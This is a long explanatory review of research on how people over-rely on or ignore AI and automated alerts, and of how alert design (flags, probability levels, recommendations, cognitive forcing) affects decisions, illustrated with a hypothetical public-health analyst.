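The dermatologists mostly kept their initial answers, whether or not the AI's advice was good. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer in 86% of cases. That alone doesn't show they could spot bad advice, because when they were wrong and the AI was right, their final answer was still wrong in 90% of cases.

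(The scoring makes it risky to compare the 86% and 90% closely. Küper and colleagues counted answers in the middle of the scale as wrong, so a small move could spoil a right answer, while a wrong answer near the far end needed a large move to become right. On average, the dermatologists moved slightly further towards correct advice than towards wrong advice.)

Several differences could explain why these dermatologists deferred so much less than the radiologists. The dermatologists committed to an answer before seeing the advice, knew that the AI would sometimes be wrong, and saw right and wrong advice in random order, with no guaranteed run of correct suggestions at the start. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered most.

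Both experiments used test images, but there is also evidence from real decisions at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used administrative records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating the cases that the tool rated most likely to end with a child's removal from home.

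The county later discovered that a technical fault had corrupted some scores, partly because database queries had wrongly returned zeros. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Their decisions had changed markedly after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

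Like the analyst with her laboratory results, the workers had evidence that didn't depend on the faulty calculation. They had heard the call and could look at the family's records themselves.

But the workers may not have known that a score was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the score was only one of several considerations, so a worker could have overridden it because of what the caller said. Such overrides would still protect families from some of the tool's errors. Many of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones. A "wrong" score here is one that differed from what the model should have produced, so it was not necessarily wrong about the child.

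De-Arteaga and colleagues contrast automation bias with algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. They note that studies of automation bias mostly involve diagnosing a present condition, such as an engine fault, while studies of algorithm aversion mostly involve predicting what people will do. If the kind of task explains the difference, the analyst should be more at risk of automation bias, because an outbreak either exists now or doesn't. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the dermatologists were also diagnosing a present condition and barely used the AI's advice.

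### Distrusting advice and accepting it anyway

An agency that asks analysts how much they trust each alert may miss over-reliance. In a small experiment with 59 nurses and 9 physicians, the answers would have been falsely reassuring. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), each participant saw 21 short fictional cases, each with an AI recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong, and participants learned after each case whether the recommendation had been correct.

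Participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in correct ones on a seven-point scale. Yet they accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). They also rejected 16% of the correct ones, although this figure includes some timeouts, which the researchers counted as rejections.

Participants' choices weren't random, and they did better than they would have by accepting or rejecting everything. But they accepted 66% of all recommendations when only 48% were correct, even though feedback showed them how often the AI was wrong. If they had simply matched their acceptance rate to the AI's accuracy, they would have accepted fewer.

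Participants could only accept or reject the advice, even though trust can vary by degrees. A nurse who has some doubts about a diagnosis may still accept it if she has no better one to offer. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that people may accept advice because it sounds plausible, saves effort or is hard to check. Their averages don't show that any particular person knowingly accepted an error. The participants came from a paid online panel that relied on self-reported professions, and most were nurses judging diagnoses, so the 50% is a poor estimate of what would happen in a clinic.

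Airline pilots have shown a similar gap between what they say and what they do. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which a warning display falsely reported an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, though, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

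*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, where a person fails to consult the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, where a person knows of that evidence but follows the system anyway. The questionnaire can't show which kind affected the pilots, but it does show that an agency can't learn how people will respond to an alert by asking them what a good response would be.

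### When each error is more likely

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants to find out what makes people defer too much to AI. Because they searched for studies of automation bias and over-reliance, their review has more evidence about following wrong advice than about ignoring right advice.

Romeo and Conti found support for an earlier conclusion that people are more likely to accept wrong advice when it is hard to verify. In one study they reviewed, by Kupfer and colleagues, 93 people chose job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard, and those who checked its recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions. Telling participants that the AI could make mistakes increased checking, but stressing their responsibility for the decision didn't.

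People can also ignore correct alerts because they are hard to check. If checking takes an hour of phone calls, the analyst may do whatever requires no check. She may send the warning if the alert comes with a ready-made one that takes one click, but she would probably move on to the next alert if this one only marks a county as worth a look.

Heavy workload and time pressure increased over-reliance on AI in the studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed. For example, Cao and colleagues found that people with less time to decide stayed closer to the AI's suggestion, while those who had longer to study the problem beforehand trusted their own judgement more.

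Most of the experiments described here offered one suggestion for each case, and participants had to answer. The analyst gets 58.5 alerts a day and can leave most of them unopened. The research on probability matching and the experience of Delphi's reviewers both suggest that people who get many false alerts will start to ignore alerts. A high workload can therefore make an analyst too quick to accept the alerts she opens and too slow to open the rest. It also leaves her less time to check series without alerts, so she has to rely more on the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, whether or not she trusts it.

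Romeo and Conti conclude that the risk of harm from a mistake doesn't significantly influence automation bias, but their evidence is thin. It includes a 40-person experiment in which participants in the high-risk condition trusted an imperfect alarm more, and research showing that consumers also over-rely on algorithms for trivial choices. High stakes may also be a good reason to act on a doubtful alert, as the earlier comparison of drawbacks and benefits showed, so following up many false alarms isn't always a sign of bias.

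Romeo and Conti found that professional experience was the most consistent protection against following wrong advice, though only a partial one. In a study by Bond and colleagues, 30 physicians read electrocardiograms, some with wrong automated diagnoses. When the automated diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell from about 85% to 42% among cardiology fellows, who were training as heart specialists, and from 86% to 27% among the other physicians.

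Experience seems to help more against false alarms than against misses. Romeo and Conti report that inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were more likely than experienced ones to accept a category that was too high, but that errors of omission were similar in all groups. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. An expert can compare a false alarm with what she knows, but when the system misses something, she has no specific claim to doubt.

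People's existing beliefs also affect which advice they accept. Three of the reviewed studies found no general automation bias. Instead, participants tended to accept recommendations that agreed with their own views and doubt those that didn't. In one, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people were more likely to follow a low performance score and end a teacher's contract when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. Romeo and Conti reply that such studies don't account for experts who express doubts about AI advice and follow it anyway, as some radiologists did in another experiment.

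### Both errors in one workplace

If people accept the alerts that fit their expectations, the same analyst can follow wrong alerts and reject right ones. For example, she may believe a false influenza alert in January, when she expects influenza, and dismiss a real one in July.

She can also make both errors without changing how she judges alerts. Suppose she opens 20 of her 58.5 alerts at random and, as before, confirms 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. On an average day, the 10 real problems and the false alerts end up as follows.

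| Result | Average number per day |
|---|---|
| Real problems she confirms | 2.5 |
| Real problems she checks and wrongly rejects | 0.6 |
| Real problems with an alert she never opens | 5.9 |
| Real problems with no alert | 1.0 |
| False alerts she confirms | 3.4 |

The analyst leaves most alerts unopened only because she has run out of time. A manager would therefore be wrong to conclude that she distrusts the software because she leaves alerts unopened, or that she trusts it too much because more than half of the actions she took were mistaken.

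Telling her to take alerts more seriously wouldn't give her more time and could lead her to confirm more false ones. Telling her to be more sceptical could make her reject more of the few correct alerts she does open. She would do better with fewer false alerts, or with laboratory results on the same screen so each check took less time.

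## What the alert says: a flag, a level, a probability or a recommendation

The designer of the agency's software decides how much of each score the analyst sees. On Tuesday the county scored 3.25, just above the threshold of 3. If the stricter setting described earlier is a threshold of 4, alerts scoring 4 or more are real 38% of the time, and alerts scoring between 3 and 4 only 7% of the time. The designer could turn the 3.25 into any of these messages.

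| Form | Message | What the analyst learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | "Respiratory admissions unusually high" | The score was at least 3 | How far above 3 it was |
| Level | "Respiratory admissions unusually high: weak alert" | The score was between 3 and 4 | Where in that range it fell |
| Probability | "7% chance of a real problem" | How often similar alerts turned out to be real | The figures behind the estimate |
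| Recommendation | "Advise county hospitals to test for influenza" | What the designer thinks she should do | The probability, and the costs the designer assumed |

With only a flag, the analyst has to judge Tuesday's alert by the average precision of all alerts, which is 15%, so she thinks it is about twice as likely to be real as it is. Showing her the alert's own probability, 7%, corrects this and lets her apply her own threshold. When she has time for only 20 checks a day, an alert has to be about 13% likely to be real to be worth checking, so she can skip this one. But the agency needs enough past days with similar scores to estimate that probability, and readers don't always understand a percentage as its author meant it.

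The recommendation gives her the least to reason with. Testing for influenza may be sensible even if the chance of an outbreak is only 7%, provided tests are cheap, but she can't tell whether the designer thought an outbreak was likely or just that tests were cheap. The advice also assumes that more people are ill. If the hospital has only changed its forms, she would learn more by phoning the hospital than by testing.

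### Graded alarms

A designer can show how strong an alert is without showing a number. Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz tested this in 1988 with what they called likelihood alarm displays. Participants did a tracking task while judging whether sets of four numbers contained a signal. A simulated monitoring system helped with the second task by using colours or synthetic speech to indicate how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that graded alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks, and that the extra information doesn't necessarily add to their load.

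Having two levels helps the analyst choose which alerts to open first. With flags alone, she picks 20 of her 58.5 alerts at random and reaches about 3 of the day's 10 real problems. With two levels, she opens all 15.9 strong alerts, which include 6 real problems. She then uses her last four checks on weak alerts and reaches another 0.3 real problems on average.

That is barely better than raising the threshold to 4, which also gave her 6. With levels, she can still look at the weak alerts on a day when she has more time. But she may start ignoring alerts labelled "weak", which include a third of the real problems the software detects.

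The levels also have to fit the decision. Chowdhury and Tanvir propose a display for security analysts that combines a corrected probability, a recommendation and an uncertainty label. They want alerts near the decision threshold to be labelled "high uncertainty", and they propose a safety rule that analysts escalate every alert with that label. With their own costs, the threshold is about 9%. But they give the label to probabilities between 45% and 55%, so an alert at 9% is labelled "low uncertainty" even though the decision could go either way. The safety rule also never changes a decision, because every alert it covers is far above 9% and would be escalated anyway.

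### How hiding detail can improve a decision

Readers sometimes do better with a flag than with the score behind it, even though the flag contains less information and a reader who weighed all the evidence perfectly could never do better with it. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, explain why and work out where the dividing line should go. Coarsening means showing a detailed score as a few levels or as a yes or no.

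One example is a loan officer who reads an application, sees an AI system's estimate of whether the applicant will repay, and approves the loan if he thinks repayment is more likely than not. Suppose he gives the AI too little weight compared with his own reading. Two applications look equally doubtful to him, but one has a fairly good AI score and the other a very good one. An ideal reader would put the chances of repayment at 60% and 89%, and approve both. The officer puts them at 46% and 67%, and approves only the second.

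The first application falls in what Dreyfuss and Hoong call a disagreement region, a range of scores where the biased reader and the ideal reader would decide differently. Suppose the bank truthfully tells him only that each score is above a certain cutoff. He can't tell the fairly good score from the very good one, so his estimate for either application is an average of 46% and 67%. If the two kinds are equally common, that average is 56.5%, and he approves both.

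The method also works on a reader who gives the AI too much weight and would approve a doubtful application on a mediocre score. The bank can pool mediocre scores with bad ones, so that the message is discouraging enough for him to refuse. A reader who almost ignores the AI is harder to help. Even "above the line" may not persuade him to approve, and the bank would have to raise the line until the message became convincing, turning away some good applicants as a result.

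If the bank knew what the officer had concluded from the paperwork, it could choose the best cutoff for each application. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that, for a biased reader, the best yes-or-no message would then always beat the full score. Usually the bank doesn't know, and has to use one cutoff for every application. Wherever it sets the cutoff, the officer will refuse some very weak-looking applications and approve some very strong-looking ones regardless of the message, so the message determines his decision only on those in between.

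If the cutoff between "yes" and "no" moves up slightly, applications that were just above it now get a "no", which changes the decision wherever the officer follows the message. Both messages also become slightly more favourable, because "yes" now covers only higher scores and "no" includes some decent ones. This changes which applications have an outcome that depends on the message.

The second effect is small if the officer is nearly undecided about following the message on only a few applications. The bank can then consider only the first effect and set the threshold at the score where approving and refusing are equally good for the applications that the message decides. If those applications look about as good on paper as applications in general, this is the threshold the bank would use if it had only the AI score and no officer, which is c / (c + V) from the earlier discussion of costs.

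In the formal version, t* is the best line and t̂ is the line for the AI score alone. If both conditions hold to within a small error ε, and the benefit has a single peak as the line moves, then

|t* − t̂| ≤ C × ε

where C is a constant. The result is practical because the bank can find t̂ without knowing anything about its officers' biases. But it only compares one yes-or-no message with another. When the bank doesn't know the officer's own reading, the theory can't settle whether the best yes-or-no message beats the full score, so Dreyfuss and Hoong ran an experiment.

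### The experiment with loan specialists

In late 2024, 149 American loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, judged simplified versions of real loan applications. After 10 practice cases, each specialist judged 10 applications in each of five conditions, in random order, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision. Correct approvals and correct refusals earned the same bonus, so the best cutoff according to the theory was 50.

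| What the specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The AI's probability of repayment | 69.8% |
| Whether the probability was above 30 | 68.8% |
| Whether it was above 50 | 73.8% |
| Whether it was above 70 | 66.6% |

The specialists did 4 percentage points better with the message that had the line at 50 than with the raw probability, and 6 points better than with no AI. They also decided about 7% faster than with the probability, saving around 3 seconds per application. When Dreyfuss and Hoong adjusted for differences between the applications, the advantage over the probability was about 3 points. The specialists did no better with the other two lines than with no AI, so simplicity alone doesn't explain the gain.

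The specialists would still have been right more often if they had approved everyone (66%) or followed the AI in every case (82%). The AI had access to everything in the application, and once its score was known, the specialists' opinions added nothing to the prediction. Overruling it therefore made the result worse on average.

This limits what the experiment can show, because any design that made the specialists more obedient would have raised their accuracy, whether or not they reasoned better. With the line at 50, they mostly followed the message when their own estimate of repayment was between 40% and 90%, and used their own judgment outside that range. They were right to follow it, but only because they had no useful knowledge of their own. The poor results at 30 and 70 don't rule out that they simply obeyed the message, since anyone who did so at 70 would have refused many applicants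 who were likely to repay.

The briefing may also have contributed. Dreyfuss and Hoong told specialists how accurate each yes-or-no message was, but for the probability they gave the average scores of people who repaid and of people who didn't. Those averages take some working out, whereas a reader can use the accuracy figures directly.

Less experienced specialists gained the most from AI help and also had the most reason to defer to it. Without AI, they were 8 points less accurate than more experienced specialists, and AI help closed about half of that gap. Dreyfuss and Hoong also predict, using a statistical model, that fitting the message to each specialist's past decisions would add another 2.5 points.

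An agency might prefer to let its staff choose the form of the alert. At the end of the experiment, 69 specialists chose the full probability, 45 a yes-or-no message and 35 no AI. The full probability was the most popular form, but it had not worked best on average. When asked what threshold they would set, many picked a number above 50.

### When the analyst knows something the software doesn't

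Unlike the loan specialists, the analyst has laboratory results that the software doesn't use. Suppose she must decide whether to warn the county about each series on a shortlist, and that a needless warning is as bad as a missed outbreak. The software gives each series a 10%, 40%, 60% or 90% probability of an outbreak. All four probabilities are accurate and equally common. The laboratory results point to the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not there is an outbreak.

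A positive result multiplies the odds of an outbreak by 4 (0.80 / 0.20), and a negative result divides them by 4.

| Software's probability | After a positive laboratory result | After a negative laboratory result | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 3% | Don't warn |
| 40% | 73% | 14% | Follow the laboratory |
| 60% | 86% | 27% | Follow the laboratory |
| 90% | 97% | 69% | Warn |

If she sees the probabilities and reasons perfectly, she is right in 90% of the cases at the two ends and 80% of those in the middle, or 85% overall.

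The software could instead replace the probability with a flag for every series above 50%, which would be the best threshold if the software were used alone. A flagged series has either a 60% or a 90% chance of being an outbreak, 75% on average. A negative laboratory result lowers that to 43%, so she doesn't warn. A series without a flag has an average chance of 25%, which a positive result raises to 57%, so she does warn. She therefore follows the laboratory every time and is right in 80% of cases.

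She has lost 5 points without making any mistake in her reasoning, because she can no longer use the flag to tell the series at 90%, where she should overrule a negative laboratory result, from the series at 60%, where she shouldn't. If the flag also made her more deferential, she would do even worse. Obeying it every time is right in only 75% of cases, which makes it the worst of these policies for her, although it was the best for the loan specialists.

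But she doesn't need the exact probability. Suppose the software showed her three levels: "unlikely" for the series at 10%, "uncertain" for those at 40% and 60%, and "likely" for those at 90%. She would follow the software when it showed "unlikely" or "likely" and the laboratory when it showed "uncertain", and she would be right in 85% of cases, as she was with the exact probability. The levels work because their boundaries lie where her own evidence stops being strong enough to change the decision. The agency has to know roughly how good that evidence is to set the boundaries.

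An analyst who handles probabilities imperfectly might still gain from the plain flag, depending on how badly she handles them. But there seems to be a limit to how much withholding detail can help. *Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) finds that a real reader's biases are hardest to correct this way in the decisions where information would be most valuable to an ideal reader.

### Showing the software's output only in some cases

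A designer can also show people the AI's estimate in only some cases, or let the AI decide some cases alone. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) compared such policies in an online experiment where people classified statements as true or false. Unlike the loan specialists, these participants contributed information beyond the AI's estimate.

Testing every possible policy on people would take too long, so Agarwal and colleagues first measured how often participants were right at each probability the AI displayed. They could then use the resulting curve to predict the effect of pooling. In the analyst's case, pooling the series at 60% and 90% gives her a message equivalent to 75%. With perfect reasoning, she is right 80% of the time at 75%, but 85% of the time on average if she sees 60% and 90% separately. Pooling reduces accuracy whenever the curve bends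 upwards like this. The researchers found that their participants' curve bent upwards, so showing the full probability was best for any case that a person decides.

The prediction assumes that people treat a pooled message, such as "above 50", like a display of its average probability. Dreyfuss and Hoong object that this fails when the person and the AI draw on the same facts. A loan officer who sees a strong application and the message "above 50" can guess that the score is well above 50. Agarwal and colleagues tested their assumption by trying five policies on people, and each time the predicted accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the actual accuracy. This supports the assumption for fact-checking, where the person and the AI may have fewer facts in common.

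When the AI was confident about a statement, participants who saw its estimate were less accurate than the AI alone. The best policy was to let the AI classify those statements by itself and to give people the ones it was uncertain about, with its probability. Giving people the uncertain ones without the probability worked about as well, because an estimate near 50% adds little to what a person already thinks.

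Some organisations want a person to decide every case. There, the full probability did best and no AI was significantly worse. A simpler "stoplight" signal with three levels was statistically indistinguishable from the full probability, which agrees with the analyst's example. (Participants saw the three levels as three different probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show whether people find colours or words easier.)

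Participants paid too little attention to the AI mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They gave the AI's estimates about the right weight. If analysts are similar, telling them how accurate the software is may help less than showing them how often they are wrong themselves.

When an alert system classifies a series as normal, nobody looks at it, so the software already decides those cases alone. Even the analyst's strong alerts are real only 38% of the time, so there are few flagged cases that the agency could safely leave to the software. This could change as software improves. Agarwal and colleagues used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. They estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol instead, the best policy would still leave some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI classify everything.

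### Flags and recommendations in chess

The yes-or-no message in the loan experiment only reported which side of 50 a score fell on, but because 50 was also the correct cutoff for approval, it worked much like an action signal. An attention signal does not indicate which answer is right. *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2025 working paper by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, compares the two kinds of signal in chess, where a computer can rate the quality of every move.

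About 300 players from 55 countries took part, from amateurs to professionals, including 36 with master titles. They played full games. In some games, the software revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it marked the same kind of moment as important but suggested no move. In the rest, the players had no help.

Players improved most on the critical move when the software revealed it, but they made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed, which they played without help. When they got an attention signal instead, they thought more carefully about the critical move and also played better afterwards. Players did better with either kind of help than with none, so the later mistakes don't seem to have cancelled the benefit of the revealed moves.

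Poulidis and colleagues call the decline the "uncharted waters" effect and attribute it to reduced effort. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* quotes one of their participants as saying, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

Laziness may not be the only reason people do badly with an AI's recommendations. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that the theoretically best move is best only for someone who can follow it up perfectly. A player who copies it may reach a position he would never have chosen and doesn't understand, and then play badly however hard he tries. The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the analyst stops thinking when she sees a recommendation, the agency could ask for her own view first. If she can't carry out the recommended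 plan, the agency should recommend a simpler one.

Attention signals gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of action signals, but less experienced players gained less and often needed more explicit help. This makes sense because knowing that a good move exists is useful only to someone who can find it. The analyst is an expert in epidemiology, so a flag on a county's admissions may be enough for her. If the alert were about an unusual pattern in the software's own behaviour, she would be closer to a novice.

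Novices may also be worse at using the explicit advice they need. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (*When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, 2025) asked tournament chess players to evaluate positions from past games, then let them revise their answers after advice from another player. When the advice was good, weaker players lost more by sticking to their first evaluation. The advisers were people, and players might take a chess computer's advice more seriously.

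In the Poulidis experiment, both the recommended moves and the attention signals were highly accurate. The players had no reason to check a recommended move, so we can't tell from the results how many bad ones they would have copied, as the students in Skitka's flight simulator often did. The attention signals marked critical moments, so a player who stopped to think had a good chance of being rewarded. Most of the analyst's flags are false alarms, so she may think hard about the first few, as the chess players did, but not about later ones.

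*AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes a separate 12-week learning experiment with more than 200 chess-club students. Everyone received attention signals while practising, and one group could also press a button to reveal the best move. Students with the button improved by 30%, compared with 64% for those without it.

The students without the button still got answers, but only after trying for themselves. When they missed the best move, the software showed and explained it. Every student received the attention signals, so the experiment can't show how much they learned from those signals. Students with the button also completed fewer training games, so less practice may explain some of the difference.

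### Supporting the steps before the decision

Flags, levels, probabilities and recommendations all give the analyst the software's conclusion. Software can instead help with earlier steps, such as finding and comparing evidence, and let her draw the conclusion herself.

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) compared recommendations with what they call continuous support, which helps a pilot throughout the decision. The study put 32 professional pilots in realistic scenarios where they had to choose another airport to land at. A pilot given a recommended airport tends to reason backwards, starting with the answer and checking whether anything is wrong with it. Continuous support is meant to let the pilot reason forwards, from the weather and the state of the aircraft to a choice.

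Zhang and colleagues found that continuous support helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system. This helps when the system lacks a relevant fact, as the analyst's software does when a hospital changes its forms. Pilots also decided faster when they had both continuous support and recommendations, so the study does not justify removing recommendations. The forward reasoning could also be disrupted. The pilots' comments suggested that designers should focus less on recommending answers and more on helping people gather information quickly.

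Faster and broader thinking doesn't guarantee a better choice of airport, and 32 pilots are too few to reveal rare but serious mistakes. Still, suppose the analyst's alert opened a page with the 66 admissions, the expected 40, the laboratory results, the neighbouring counties and any recent changes in how the hospital records patients. If that cut the time for a check from 20 minutes to 10, she could make 40 checks a day instead of 20. Even if she still picked alerts at random, she would reach about 6 of the 10 real problems instead of 3. With strong and weak levels as well, she would reach between 7 and 8, still without being told what to conclude.

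## When the alert appears and whether it interrupts

Gathering the evidence on one page would make each alert quicker to check, but the designer still has to decide when the analyst sees the software's conclusion. It could appear before the evidence, after she has formed a view, or only if she asks for it. The designer also has to decide whether an alert waits in a list or stops her work until she answers it.

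### Four sequences

Suppose the analyst is already looking at the county on Tuesday because she reviews a few quiet counties every week. The software could give her its conclusion in four ways.

| Sequence | What she sees | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alert first | "Unusually high", then the data | She looks for reasons to agree |
| Own judgement first | The data, then the alert once she has recorded a view | She defends the view she recorded |
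| Alert on request | The data, with a button that shows the alert | She never presses the button |
| Alert after a delay | The data, then the alert 30 seconds later | She waits without thinking |

Most systems show the alert first. This risks anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. If the analyst reads "unusually high" before she sees the graph, she may look for signs of an outbreak and overlook the hospital's new form. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites earlier work by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions when they decided for themselves before seeing a recommendation.

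Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, point out that people who judge first still anchor, but on their own prediction, and then have to make sense of the system's answer. The dermatologists described earlier answered first and then barely used advice that was better than their own judgement. Judging first may therefore suit people who defer too much to the system but harm those who already defer too little.

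### What a recorded first judgement shows

If the analyst records her view before she sees the alert, the agency can tell whether the alert changed her mind. Suppose she accepts 40 false alerts in a year. Her records might show that she had already judged 25 of them to be outbreaks, and that she changed from the right answer to the wrong one in the other 15 after seeing the alert. Without those records, the agency couldn't tell how many of the 40 mistakes the alerts caused.

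The alert caused her mistake in only those 15 cases, so a warning about trusting the software too much could prevent at most 15 mistakes. In the other 25, the data misled both her and the software, and she needs better evidence, such as a note that the hospital has changed its forms. The same records would show how often the alert corrected her and how often she kept a wrong answer after a correct alert.

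An analyst in a hurry can enter "probably nothing" every time, which makes the alert seem far more influential than it is in the records. People also change their minds just from looking twice. The records don't show what would have happened with the alert-first design either, because someone who has committed to an answer may resist an alert that would have swayed her if she had seen it before answering.

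### When the alert is what brings up the case

The analyst usually can't judge before the alert appears, because she wouldn't have opened the county's page without it. The closest alternative is to let her inspect the raw data before she sees the score. The software adds the county to her list without a score or a description of the problem. She opens the graph, the laboratory results and the neighbouring counties, and records "probably illness", "probably a recording change" or "can't tell". She sees the score of 3.25 and the words "unusually high" only after she has recorded her answer.

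She still knows that the software picked the county, and she should take that into account, because a county with an alert is much more likely to have a real problem. The design hides only how strong the alert is and what kind of problem the software flagged.

Hiding an alert's strength conflicts with the earlier advice to open strong alerts first. The agency can avoid most of the conflict by having the software choose the day's 20 cases, about 16 with strong alerts and 4 with weak ones, and shuffle them. The analyst reaches as many real problems as she would if she could see each alert's strength, but she doesn't know which alerts are strong until she has recorded her own view.

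The agency could also add a few series without alerts to the list, so that being on it is weaker evidence of a problem. But each of these takes up a check, and very few contain a real problem.

### The cognitive forcing experiment

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that the person thinks before seeing or accepting its answer. The idea comes from medicine, where it includes checklists, diagnostic time-outs and asking a doctor to rule out an alternative. Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI advice in an experiment that later researchers often build on.

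In one experiment, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from about ten options, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it failed, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was already low in carbohydrate.

Some participants had no AI. Others immediately saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation, and one version also included a note when the AI was uncertain. In the three forcing designs, participants answered before seeing the suggestion and could then update their answer, clicked a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

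| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but much of it remained. When the AI was wrong, people without AI help still did far better than either group that had it. Forcing also didn't improve accuracy across all the questions, which suggests that participants took less of the good advice too. By a rough calculation from these averages, the forcing group answered about 67% of questions correctly when the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately.

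At those rates, forcing would do more good than harm only if the AI were wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. The analyst's alerts are wrong far more often than that, but someone who sees so many false alarms may not over-rely on them even without forcing.

The experiment doesn't show which forcing design is best. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three, and each participant used only two of the study's nine designs (three of which the paper doesn't report). The stakes were also low, and the researchers excluded 49 of the 260 people they recruited because those participants kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate.

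When the AI was wrong, participants tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. This is a problem for an agency that chooses software by asking its staff which version they prefer. The dislike was mild, however. On a five-point scale, participants' willingness to use the system often was 3.6 on average for the forcing designs and 3.8 for the immediate suggestions, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants did find the forcing designs significantly more complex.

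The benefit also depended on a personality trait called Need for Cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (both the ingredient and its best replacement) from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait. Among people low in it, the rise from 3% to 6% could have been chance. On the easier task of finding the ingredient to replace, though, both groups improved by about 20 percentage points. People high in the trait gained the most but disliked forcing, while people low in it rated both kinds of design about equally.

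A 30-second wait on each of 20 cases would take the analyst 10 minutes a day, or half the time she needs for one check. The wait is worthwhile if she spends it studying the graph, but she could spend it reading email. Writing down her view takes longer, but a colleague can then look at it.

### Choosing the form of help for each case

If forcing helps only some people in some cases, software could choose when to use it. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tried this with a task in which participants picked the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person. The system could give no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or both only when the participant asked.

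The researchers first gave 142 people these forms of help more or less at random. They then used reinforcement learning, a method that learns which actions bring the highest reward. The reward for each decision was

r = (1 − λ) × p + λ × d

where p is 1 if the person answered correctly, d is 1 if the person later answered a question on the same topic correctly without help, and λ sets how much learning counts. To maximise accuracy, they set λ to zero and ignored later decisions. The method then amounts to a lookup table of 64 situations, each with the form of help that had led to the most correct answers. A situation combined the topic, the person's Need for Cognition, two measures of the person's knowledge, and whether the AI was right.

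In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, people whose help came from this table were more accurate than people who always received a recommendation with an explanation. Some groups also did better than the AI alone. In the second experiment, for example, people low in Need for Cognition were right 77% of the time with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time.

But the last item in the lookup table explains much of this success. The researchers told the system when the AI was wrong, and it had learned to withhold help in those cases. No real system has this information. With only two plans to choose from, knowing that the recommendation was wrong would also reveal the right answer. AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations*, a press release about the work, describes the system as taking account of how confident the AI is, which is a much weaker guide to whether it is wrong.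 The results show how much an agency could gain by recognising its software's errors in advance, but not how to do it.

The work also found that people high in Need for Cognition opened on-request advice 52% of the time, while people low in it did so only 21% of the time. Alerts on request therefore give many people almost no help.

In the larger experiment, people low in Need for Cognition who received only explanations learned more than those who also received recommendations, but they followed the AI's errors more often. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people may engage with a misleading explanation and find it plausible.

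### AI as a second reader

In medical imaging, an AI system that shows its assessment after the clinician's first reading acts as a second reader. This order is practical because the clinician has to read every image anyway. Two recent studies recorded what happened when clinicians then saw the AI's assessment.

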